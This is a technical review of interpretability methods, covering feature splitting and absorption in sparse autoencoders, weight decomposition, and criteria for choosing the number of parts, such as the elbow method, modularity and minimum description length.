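Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 features. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. The count of 657 depends on the similarity threshold for a close match, which the researchers chose after looking at the data. For two Gemma SAEs they chose 0.4.

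Larger SAEs are more complete, but their features may be less atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can describe any coloured shape with six features, two of which are active at once, or with nine features, one for each combination, of which only one is active at a time. A penalty on active features therefore favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features once the dictionary is large enough to include it.

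To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

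However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. These general concepts therefore do not fully account for the Einstein direction, and the remainder might be specific to Einstein. A network could also have a separate concept of Einstein whose direction lies near those of related concepts, and the meta-SAE would still decompose that direction.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. The effect of dictionary size varied across datasets when they used single SAE features to detect known properties of text, such as language or sentiment. Their largest dictionary was far smaller than the largest that other researchers have trained.

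### Why optimal dictionaries split hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, argues that splitting and absorption follow from the objective itself, rather than from failures of training that better training might fix. The theory covers dictionaries that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, where directions have length one and strengths cannot be negative. Dorrell derives conditions that every optimum must satisfy, whatever the data.

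One condition concerns pairs of features. Take features i and j, with an angle θ between their directions, and rescale the strength of j as

sⱼ = (fⱼ − average of fⱼ) / (average of fⱼ),

which equals −1 whenever j is off. On the inputs where i is off, the range of sⱼ must include −cos θ. Suppose that i is "dog" and j is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so sⱼ is always −1 there. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a parent and a child that is never active without it, unless the two are identical in direction.

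Splitting and absorption are two ways to avoid this conflict. Splitting gives each breed its own feature and drops "dog". Absorption keeps a feature that looks like "dog" but is active only on dogs whose breed has no feature of its own. In both cases, no two of these features are active at the same time. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "other dogs".

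Splitting also has no natural stopping point under this objective. If an input activates two features at right angles, each with strength 1, the total strength is 2. A single feature pointing in the input's direction would need a strength of only √2, about 1.41. With an unlimited dictionary, one optimum gives every input its own feature, except for inputs that can share a direction and those too close to the dictionary's constant term to need one. No real SAE comes near this limit, but it means that enlarging the dictionary need not lead towards a fixed set of basic features.

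Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found none that broke the pairwise condition on the kind of text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In French text, for example, a feature for French loan words was active whenever a feature for words like "as" was. Two features can therefore form a hierarchy in one kind of text and not in another.

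A single input on which the child is clearly active without its parent is enough to pass this test, because most features have such a low average strength that one such input makes the range of sⱼ wide enough. The test therefore excludes only perfect hierarchies, and real features have exceptions. However, imperfect hierarchies can also be distorted. In the simulation by Chanin and colleagues, partial absorption still occurred when 5 per cent of the child's occurrences were without its parent.

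### A theory in which basic features exist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite end. They suppose that basic features exist and work out what SAEs should then find. Their postulate is that a model represents each text x as

f(x) = Az(x),

where the M columns of A are the directions of the basic features, or atoms, and z(x) gives their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. The directions must also be different enough for the strengths to be recoverable from f(x).

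If the texts cover the combinations of atoms richly enough, this description is close to unique. No other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than K active features, and any dictionary with fewer than M features in total needs at least 2K active features for some texts. This rules out the "blue square" shortcut, because one feature can replace "blue" and "square" only if the two always occur in the same proportion, and their strengths vary.

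A real SAE is smaller than M and only approximates the activations. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE should keep the common atoms it has already found and add rarer ones. The proof needs several assumptions:

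- The SAE can use the same number of active features per input, K, as the atoms require.
- Its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.
- No atom always brings another with it. Whenever one is active, every other atom has at least some fixed chance of being absent.
- The strengths of active atoms are spread over a range instead of concentrating on a few values.

If the frequency of the atoms falls with their rank i as i^−α, with α above 1, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of m features recovers only about m^(1−1/α) atoms, up to a constant factor. For α = 2 and m = 4,096, that is about 64 atoms. Simulated SAEs recovered far more, which the theorem does not explain.

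The assumption that no atom is always accompanied by another excludes hierarchies, so a second theorem covers families of one parent and two children. It guarantees features that are active on the same inputs as the parent and each child, though their directions may differ from those of the atoms. It also assumes that a child can be stronger than its parent. When it is, full absorption would make the parent feature negative by subtracting the child's strength from the parent's, but SAE features cannot be negative. Whether absorption carries no penalty therefore depends partly on how strong parents and children are in real networks, which neither proof establishes.

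### Which features survive as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts. Each SAE has a fixed limit on active features per input rather than a penalty. The limit rises from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the two largest.

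A feature counted as persistent if every larger SAE had a match for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. No feature could be matched twice in the same comparison. About 70 per cent of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features were persistent. The table also shows the results of retraining the smaller SAE with 128 active features while leaving the larger ones unchanged.

| Size of smaller SAE | Original limit on active features | Gemini, original limit | Nemotron, original limit | Gemini, limit of 128 | Nemotron, limit of 128 |
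|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries mostly break up the features of smaller ones. But comparing directions cannot rule out absorption, because in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, absorption changes the inputs on which the parent feature is active but not the direction *a* that it writes. Peng and colleagues also matched features by the correlation between their activations, which is better evidence, and 59.7 per cent of the Gemini features and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron features still persisted at 4,096.

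More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, though less clearly so in the smallest SAEs. The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five selections of the data, including one with only Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent. The similarity of the data alone would therefore not produce this much agreement.

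Larger SAEs also had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a growing number of narrow ones, while k-means clusters of the same texts only became smaller as their number grew. This is partly because k-means puts each text in only one cluster. With about 90 million texts, the average cluster must shrink from roughly 175,000 texts at 512 clusters to under 700 at 131,072. An SAE can add narrow features without shrinking its broad ones, because a recipe for hash browns can activate "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns" at once. The comparison shows what overlap makes possible, but k-means could not have kept many broad clusters however the data were structured.

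### How parent features disappear and return

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that a parent feature that splits as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues explain this with a hierarchy of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, an SAE learns a mixture that is active on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately, including the parent, "pet".

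They found this pattern for some first letters of English words. The table shows how often the feature chosen to detect an initial "a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

| Size of Gemini SAE | Active features per input | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

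In the middle SAE, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the words that begin with those letters, and the "a" feature missed them. Its direction was still close to that of the "a" feature in the largest SAE, so a comparison of directions could easily count the feature as persistent.

Besides its larger dictionary, the largest SAE in the table had four times as many active features per input. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active features too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting. In the pet example, describing a dog takes two active features if "pet" and "dog" are separate, but only one if they are merged. A tight limit can therefore force them to merge even in a large dictionary. Because the SAEs differed in both dictionary size and active features, the return of the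 letter "a" is not clear evidence for the effect of dictionary size.

The limit on active features may help to reconcile these results with Dorrell's theory. Under a penalty on total strength, a second active feature is always penalized, so an exact hierarchy is unstable however small the penalty is. A fixed limit allows a second feature without penalty until the limit is reached. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features, such as "music" and "jazz", in their largest Gemini SAE. These pairs do not contradict Dorrell's result either, since the search did not require the broader feature to be active whenever the narrower one was.

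But raising the limit has drawbacks. The retrained SAEs with 128 active features had fewer persistent directions in five of the six comparisons above. In the Gemma SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied, more active features meant less absorption but more false positives from the features for first letters. The F1 scores of these features were highest with about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of SAEs is not enough to solve absorption.

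### From embeddings to the inner layers of language models

Most of the evidence for splitting and absorption comes from the residual streams of language models, while the evidence against them comes from embeddings. An embedding summarises a whole text and is the final output of its model. An activation in a residual stream belongs to a single token, and later layers use it to predict what comes next. It may need to hold temporary results that a summary would leave out. It may also involve more concepts at once, and the theory requires the number of active features to match the number of concepts.

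Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. Their explanation suggests a reason for the results of Leask and colleagues. The GPT-2 SAEs in that study grew 128-fold, while the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44. If too few features were active, the larger SAEs would have had to merge general concepts into specific features, and the meta-SAE would have found those general concepts inside the "Einstein" feature. Repeating the experiment with more active features would test this.

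Embeddings also make it harder to show that a model uses a feature. Chanin and colleagues could ablate the "short" feature and check whether the model still named the first letter. An embedding is the model's final output, so there are no later layers for an ablation to affect. Stable directions in the embedding show how the model organises information about texts, but not which parts it uses in its computation.

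### Why removable weights should resist splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues try to prevent splitting by decomposing weights instead of activations. On every input, a second trained network gives each rank-one subcomponent c of a weight matrix a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1. Training then runs the language model with altered weights,

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where each m_c can be anything between g_c and 1,

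and penalises changes in its output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training picks some of the multipliers m_c at random and others to do the most damage, while keeping the importances low.

An SAE sets its inactive features to zero, and its training loss doesn't depend on what would happen if they were on, so narrow features incur little penalty. Suppose that a weight decomposition split one mechanism into ten subcomponents, each producing the right output for one kind of input. The output would be correct if only the relevant subcomponent were on. But the other nine respond to much the same directions in the activations, and the method may leave any of them on. The output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction, so training would penalise the split.

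The argument holds only as far as the decomposition meets this demand, which it does imperfectly. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, and 25 after 160 steps. For comparison, Shilov and colleagues counted 0.7 as a substantial change when they ablated groups of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but some splits might survive the weaker search used in training.

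To test for splitting, the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run, from about 19,000 to 156,000. In each case only 6,500 to 7,000 were live, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Accuracy and sparsity also stayed about the same. They compared this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP layer from its input. When the transcoders' dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of live features grew almost in proportion.

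This is good evidence that capacity does not set the method's granularity, at least for a small language model. It does not show that the network has about 7,000 parts. The main run had 9,972 live subcomponents by a slightly different count, although its capacity was within the tested range. The penalties may matter more than capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently used subcomponents because some had combined two unrelated computations. Changing its strength could change how finely the method divides the weights.

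Splitting was also tested directly by comparing the output directions of parts found at different sizes. In the smaller transcoder, 57.0 per cent of features had more than one match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in the larger one. Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents from the smallest run had more than one match in the largest run.

The figure could also be low because few subcomponents had any match at all. Between runs that differed only in their random seed, the best match for a subcomponent's output direction had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders with their usual training. If runs of different sizes match no better than that, many subcomponents will have no match above 0.5, and very few can have two. The larger transcoder dictionary also had about eight times as many live features as the smaller one, which gave more candidates for a second match, while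 the number of live subcomponents hardly changed.

Bushnaq and colleagues report similar results for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which partly answers this objection, since more subcomponents should have at least one match at 0.3. Reporting what share had exactly one match would be a clearer test. A high share would suggest that the larger run had found the same parts again, while a low share would mean that the two runs had divided the weights differently, despite using about the same number of parts.

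## Criteria for choosing the number of parts

Most decomposition methods return as many parts as the researcher asks for, so the researcher needs a criterion for choosing the number. Fit to the data almost always improves as the number of parts grows, so the criterion has to weigh fit against something else, such as a random baseline or the length of the description.

### Standard criteria for clusters

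The elbow method plots the error of k-means, the total squared distance from points to their centres, against k, the number of clusters. The error falls to zero once every point has its own cluster, so the method instead takes the k at which the curve bends and flattens. This requires a clear bend, but the curve looks bent on any plot even for points spread evenly over a square, which have no clusters. Their error falls roughly as 1/k, and the apparent bend moves when the plot covers a wider range of k. In *Clustering methods and Bayesian inference* (2020), a study of patients with immune disorders, the elbow was compatible with three, four or five clusters. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) suggests that reviewers should probably reject conclusions that rely on the method.

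Researchers often choose the dictionary size of an SAE in a similar way. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical image segmentation, compared expansion factors (the size of the dictionary relative to the activations) of 8, 16 and 32. It chose 16 because smaller dictionaries gave broad features, while larger ones split features and left many that never fired. The choice is reasonable, but it is based on only three expansion factors and a judgement about which features are too broad.

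The silhouette measures how well separated the clusters are. If a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). The best number of clusters, k, is the one with the highest average silhouette. The measure works well for compact, well-separated clusters. It is undefined at k = 1, so it cannot show that the data have no clusters. For the patients, the average was highest at four clusters and almost as high at three. In *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (2024), it was highest at 11 clusters with one distance measure and 12 with another, while tree diagrams of successive merges suggested between three and six.

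The gap statistic compares the logarithm of the clustering error with its average on random points spread evenly over the same range, and looks for the k at which the real value is furthest below that average. Unlike the silhouette, it can return a single cluster. But evenly spread points are a weak baseline for a network's activations, which can be correlated and uneven without forming clusters. Filan and colleagues used a more demanding baseline of shuffled networks, which kept the distribution of weights in each layer.

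The eigengap criterion is specific to spectral clustering. If a graph consists of k disconnected pieces, k eigenvalues of its Laplacian are zero. If the pieces are weakly connected, there should be k small eigenvalues followed by a jump, so the criterion sets k to the number of eigenvalues before the largest jump. This works poorly when much of each group's connection weight is on connections to neurons outside the group. In the earlier example, where neurons 1 to 4 fire together and so do neurons 3 to 6, the eigenvalues are 0, 2/3 and then 4/3 four times. The jumps after the first and second eigenvalues are equal, so the criterion does not determine whether to use one cluster or two. Choosing two, the true number, would still give the wrong groups, because the real ones overlap.

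The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires a probability model of the clusters, usually one in which each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud. For a model with p fitted parameters, n data points and a maximum likelihood of P,

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln P,

and the lowest value is best. If a real cluster has another shape, two or three clouds fit it better than one. The improvement in ln P grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with ln n. With millions of activation vectors, BIC will therefore tend to split such a cluster, and the number of clusters will depend on how much text the researcher recorded.

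*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) points out that most criteria for choosing the number of clusters, k, assume something about the clusters' shape. It also shows that stability under small changes to the data, a popular alternative, generally cannot detect that k is too small. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* prefers BIC and the gap statistic to the elbow, but argues that there is no optimal number of clusters, because which grouping is interesting depends on the user.

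### The resolution limit of modularity

Community detection methods often choose the number of groups themselves by maximising modularity. For a graph with L links,

Q = Σ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²],

where lₛ is the number of links inside group s and dₛ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share to expect if the links were random but every node kept its degree.

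Maximising Q can merge groups that are obviously separate. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, consider a ring of 30 cliques with five nodes each, in which a single link joins each clique to the next. Every clique has 10 internal links, so the graph has 300 + 30 = 330 links, and the degrees in each clique add up to 22. The natural partition scores

Q = 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] ≈ 0.876.

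If neighbouring cliques merge in pairs, each group has 21 internal links and a total degree of 44:

Q = 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] ≈ 0.888.

The table adds the score for groups of three.

| Partition | Share of links inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 single cliques | 0.909 | 0.033 | 0.876 |
| 15 pairs | 0.955 | 0.067 | 0.888 |
| 10 groups of three | 0.970 | 0.100 | 0.870 |

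Merging the cliques into pairs puts 15 more links inside the groups, which outweighs the rise in the expected share. The expected number of links between two cliques shrinks as the graph grows, so in a large enough graph even a single link between them is more than expected. For n cliques of m nodes, the natural partition, with one clique per group, scores higher than the pairs only if m(m − 1) + 2 > n. With five nodes per clique the limit is 22, so 20 cliques stay separate and 24 merge into pairs, although the cliques and the links between them are the same.

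More generally, two groups of equal size that share one link and each have one more link to the rest of the graph merge when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links. In the ring, this threshold is 12.8, and each clique has 10 internal links. Groups with many outside links can merge with up to L/4 internal links each. Adding layers to the analysis of a graph of neurons can therefore change the groups found in the existing layers. Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that any group found by modularity may be a combination of smaller ones, and recommend looking for further structure inside each group.

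### Why a tunable resolution does not solve the problem

A common remedy is to multiply the expected share by a resolution parameter γ. In the ring of cliques, any γ a little above 1.36 restores the natural partition. This works because all the cliques are the same size. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) proves that the remedy can fail when sizes vary.

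Their argument starts from two groups with total degree K each and v links between them. Merging them raises the score if

2v > γK²/L.

Two small groups joined by one link should stay apart. Setting v = 1, this requires

γ > 2L/K².

A large group whose W internal links are random should stay whole, since it has no structure inside. Its two halves each have a total degree of about W. Suppose that even the best division into halves cuts a share h of its links, so v = hW. The halves stay together if

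γ < 2hL/W.

No γ meets both conditions if K² < W/h. This inequality doesn't include L, the size of the whole graph, so the conflict depends only on the groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato give an example with two cliques of 13 nodes and a random group in which each node has about 100 links. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, any γ low enough to keep it whole merges the cliques. The argument uses an approximate formula for h, which they checked by simulation. They also accept splitting the random group into single nodes as correct, and a much larger γ can do this while keeping the cliques whole. But this fails if two linked nodes in the random group have few enough links, which is very likely when the number of links per node varies widely.

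They then tested the method on artificial graphs of 10,000 nodes with groups of 10 to 1,000 nodes. Only 10 or 30 per cent of each node's links led outside its group, so the groups were easy to find by other means. The method still misclassified at least 10 per cent of the nodes at every value of γ. The partitions it found had higher scores than the true ones, so a better search would not have helped. But when group sizes differed by less than a factor of ten, a well-chosen γ gave excellent results.

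Shilov and colleagues grouped the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B using an objective from the same family, one that subtracts γ for every pair of neurons in a group. It avoids the dependence on L because whether two cliques in the ring merge depends only on the links and pairs between them. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that it too failed on graphs with a wide range of group sizes. The groups in Llama range from two neurons to more than a hundred, so any one resolution probably merges some mechanisms and splits others. This would help explain why Shilov and colleagues needed about six resolutions before their coverage of prompts levelled off.

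*Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (Chen, Kuzmin and Szymanski, 2015) builds a search algorithm on modularity density, a score from earlier work meant to avoid both wrongly merging and wrongly splitting groups. In the paper's tests on real and artificial graphs, this score agreed better than ordinary modularity with measures based on the known groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato suspect, however, that any method that optimises one score over a whole graph will make both errors when group sizes vary enough.

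### Description length as a criterion

The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the standard two-part version, which minimises

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model H, and the second term is the number needed to describe the data x once the model is known. A more complex model is preferable only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the description of the model.

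*K*-Means* (2025) uses this principle to choose k while clustering. Describing each point takes log₂ k bits to identify its cluster, plus the bits needed to encode its displacement from the cluster's centre. Doubling the number of clusters adds one bit per point, so it shortens the description only if it saves more than that on the displacements. That saving depends on the distribution the researcher assumes around each centre. If the researcher fixes the distribution's width in advance, multiplying all the data by ten increases the bits needed for the displacements and leads to more clusters, even though the points' relative positions haven't changed.

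The code for cluster names matters too. *Stochastic complexity of vectors containing cluster structure* (2026) encodes the list of cluster assignments together with the data. Such a code can give larger clusters shorter names. If there are two clusters and one contains 90 per cent of the points, naming the cluster takes about 0.47 bits per point on average instead of one. A criterion that uses log₂ k bits to name each of k clusters therefore overestimates the code length when there are a few large clusters and many small ones.

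### How Bushnaq and colleagues cluster subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues use MDL to cluster the subcomponents of a language model's weights into mechanisms that can span several matrices. The procedure has five steps:

1. At each token, mark a subcomponent as active if its causal importance is above 0.01.
2. Treat a group as active wherever at least one of its members is. Let sᵢ be the number of tokens on which group i is active, and let its rank rᵢ be the number of subcomponents in it.
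3. Define the cost of a grouping into k groups as Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ).
4. Start with every subcomponent in its own group and merge two groups at a time. Rank all possible merges by how much they change the cost, then pick one at random, with each merge about 18 per cent less likely than the one ranked above it.
5. Continue until one group remains, then go back to the point at which merging stopped lowering the cost.

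The random choice in step 4 helps the search avoid merges that look best at the time but lead to a worse grouping later. It also means two runs can give different groups.

The two terms of the description length measure the information that two different readers need. A reader who already has the full list of groups needs log₂ k bits to learn that a particular one is active. A reader who wants to understand a single token without that list needs the weights themselves, which take longer to describe as the rank rises. The parameter α sets how much the second term counts. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the bits needed to send the list of groups, because the list is sent only once and its contribution becomes negligible for a large dataset.

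### When two subcomponents merge

Consider two subcomponents that are each active on s tokens. Let c be the share of one's tokens on which the other is active too. As separate groups, they cost

2s(log₂ k + α).

If they merge, the new group has rank two and is active wherever either of them is. That is s + s − cs = (2 − c)s tokens. When k is large, log₂(k − 1) is almost the same as log₂ k, so the merged group costs about

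(2 − c)s(log₂ k + 2α).

Merging is cheaper if (2 − c)(log₂ k + 2α) < 2(log₂ k + α), which simplifies to 2α(1 − c) < c log₂ k, or

α < c/(1 − c) × log₂(k)/2.

With k = 1,024, log₂ k is 10, so subcomponents that are active together half the time (c = 0.5) merge if α is below 5, and those with c = 0.9 merge if α is below 45.

Bushnaq and colleagues give the same threshold, but their printed formula for the change in cost uses cs, the number of tokens on which both subcomponents are active, where it should use (2 − c)s, the number on which at least one is active. With cs, merging would always lower the cost, and the best subcomponents to merge would be those that are never active together. Only (2 − c)s gives their threshold, and it also matches their definition of an active group.

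The same criterion applies to a general subcomponent and a specific one that is never active without it. If the specific one is active on a share f of the tokens where the general one is active, the two merge when α < f/(1 − f) × log₂ k. With α = 5 and k = 1,024, they merge only if f exceeds one third. A rare special case therefore keeps its own group, even though the general mechanism is active whenever it is.

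The approximation above leaves out a small saving: with one group fewer, naming any group takes slightly fewer bits. Over the whole dataset, this saves about 1.44 times the average group's number of active tokens. Merging two equally frequent subcomponents that are never active together adds 2αs to the rank term. The merge therefore still lowers the cost if

s < 0.72/α × the average number of active tokens per group.

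With α = 5, that covers subcomponents less than about a seventh as common as the average group. The method could therefore group unrelated subcomponents together because they are rare. A fuller code, which gave rare groups longer names than common ones, would change this saving.

### The choice of α

The researcher sets α instead of the number of groups, but α largely determines that number. At α = 0, the grouping that takes the fewest bits puts everything in one group, since naming the only group takes no bits. At a very high α, almost nothing merges except subcomponents that are always active together.

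A useful α is far smaller than the number of bits needed to describe the weights, so it expresses how much the researcher wants to avoid large groups rather than an actual description length. The largest matrices in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed have dimensions 768 and 3,072, so a rank-one piece takes 3,840 numbers to describe. If α were set to the bits this takes, at eight per number, it would be about 30,700. With k = 1,024, two such subcomponents would then merge only if they were active together more than 99.98 per cent of the time, and clustering would do almost nothing.

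Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing α by deciding how often two subcomponents should be active together before they count as one. This is easier to judge than the number of groups in a whole network, which then follows from the data. But the threshold set by a given α changes with the number of groups, so whether two parts belong together depends partly on the size of the whole collection, as it does with modularity. With α = 5, two equally frequent subcomponents merge above c = 0.43 if there are 10,000 groups, but only above 0.60 if there are 100.

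The clustering is also based only on whether subcomponents are active on the same token, so it cannot connect two that an attention mechanism uses on different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and acknowledge that their groups may not be the best ones. They seldom used the clustering, so little of their analysis depends on it.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes an earlier weight decomposition method that built MDL into training. The method aimed to minimise the bits needed to describe the components active on each input, including log₂ C bits to identify each active component among the C available. Bushnaq and colleagues note that clustering after training has a disadvantage by comparison, because training has already required the network to work when each subcomponent is switched off independently, even those later grouped together.

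### Description length for sparse autoencoders

SAEs raise the same question about dictionary size. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations in two parts: the strengths of the active features on each token, and the dictionary that turns them back into activations. If A features are active on a token, the dictionary has D features, and each strength takes B bits, the first part needs at most about

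A(B + log₂ D) bits.

A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features, but identifying each one takes more bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and seven bits per strength, the formula gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly, also at seven bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The comparison is not quite fair, since the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance.

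At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The formula gives about 2,006 bits per token for this dictionary, but they report 13,993 because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE's description is still shorter, but by much less than they report.

Because the formula leaves out the dictionary, it can give a lookup table a far lower total than the SAE. Suppose the dictionary contains one entry for each of the 100 million tokens in a dataset. Only one feature is active at a time, so each token takes about 27 bits to identify that feature and seven to record its strength. Ayonrinde and colleagues omit the dictionary because its size does not grow with the data. That is reasonable for the SAE, whose dictionary adds only 1.3 bits per token at seven bits per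 number. But the lookup table needs a new 5,376-bit entry for every token. Counting the dictionary, or measuring the error on new text, rules the table out.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, all with about the same reconstruction error, and compared description lengths. Very sparse SAEs had features that resembled whole digits, while dense ones had features for small fragments. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest description, and their features resembled pen strokes, which several digits can share. The result is encouraging, but the researchers set the permitted error by hand, and the dataset is far simpler than a language model's activations.

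Description length can also discourage feature splitting. Suppose that concepts A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE can have one feature for each concept, or three features that are never active together, one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both. The table gives the average number of active features and the number of bits needed to specify which features are active, if each feature has its own code.

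| How often A and B occur together | Active features, two-feature version | Active features, three-feature version | Bits, two-feature version | Bits, three-feature version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The three-feature version always has fewer active features, so a sparsity penalty favours it in both cases. Description length favours it only when A and B occur together often.

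Even for the same data, the best set of features also depends on the kind of code the researcher allows. Suppose that "animal" applies to 10 per cent of inputs and "bird" to half of those. If every feature has its own code, separate features for "animal" and "bird" take 0.755 bits on average. Features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.573 bits, so this criterion favours the absorbed version that Chanin and colleagues regard as a fault. If the code instead encodes "bird" only when "animal" applies, the original pair takes 0.569 bits, the fewest of the three. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a similar example to argue for SAEs with a hierarchy.

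### A code that counts the error and the dictionary

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) uses a more complete code to choose how many dimensions a part should have. The method replaces each direction in an SAE with a block of b directions that switch on and off together. A block's strength shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety of the concept it is. The code has four terms: which blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose code length is spread over the dataset.

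Identifying active blocks takes fewer bits than identifying their directions separately. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 30 directions individually out of 3,000 would take about 239 bits. But larger blocks also require more numbers for each active block, and eventually those numbers take more bits than the grouping saves.

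For activations from the vision model DINOv3, the description was shortest when blocks had two to four dimensions. Reconstruction error could not be used to choose the block size, because it kept falling as blocks grew, as the dictionary grew and as more blocks were active. Fel and colleagues set the permitted error according to the model's performance on other tasks. Classifying and segmenting images still worked when the activations kept about 80 per cent of their variance, but estimating depth needed about 90 per cent. Setting the error this way is less arbitrary than choosing it by hand, though it ties the result to those tasks. The best block size also fell somewhat as the number of blocks increased.

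A separate measurement gives better evidence about the model. Fel and colleagues allowed blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many each effectively used. The average levelled off at around three, even when the limit was higher. The number of parts still depends on their form. In the image classifier InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE features each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, while a single block covered every angle, so curve detection can count as many parts or as one.

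The three applications of MDL to networks differ in what they leave out and what the researcher has to set.

| Method | What it describes | Bits for the error | Bits for the dictionary | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde and colleagues | Activations | No, the error has a fixed limit | Not in the formula above | Permitted error |
| Fel and colleagues | Activations | Yes | Yes | Permitted error |
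| Bushnaq and colleagues | Weights used on each token | No | No | α |

### Short descriptions and single concepts

Even a perfect measure of description length might not select the parts that researchers want. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies the conflict between efficiency and having one concept per feature, measuring efficiency by the number of active features rather than by bits. If two concepts always occur together, the most efficient SAE represents both with a single feature, because then one feature is active instead of two.

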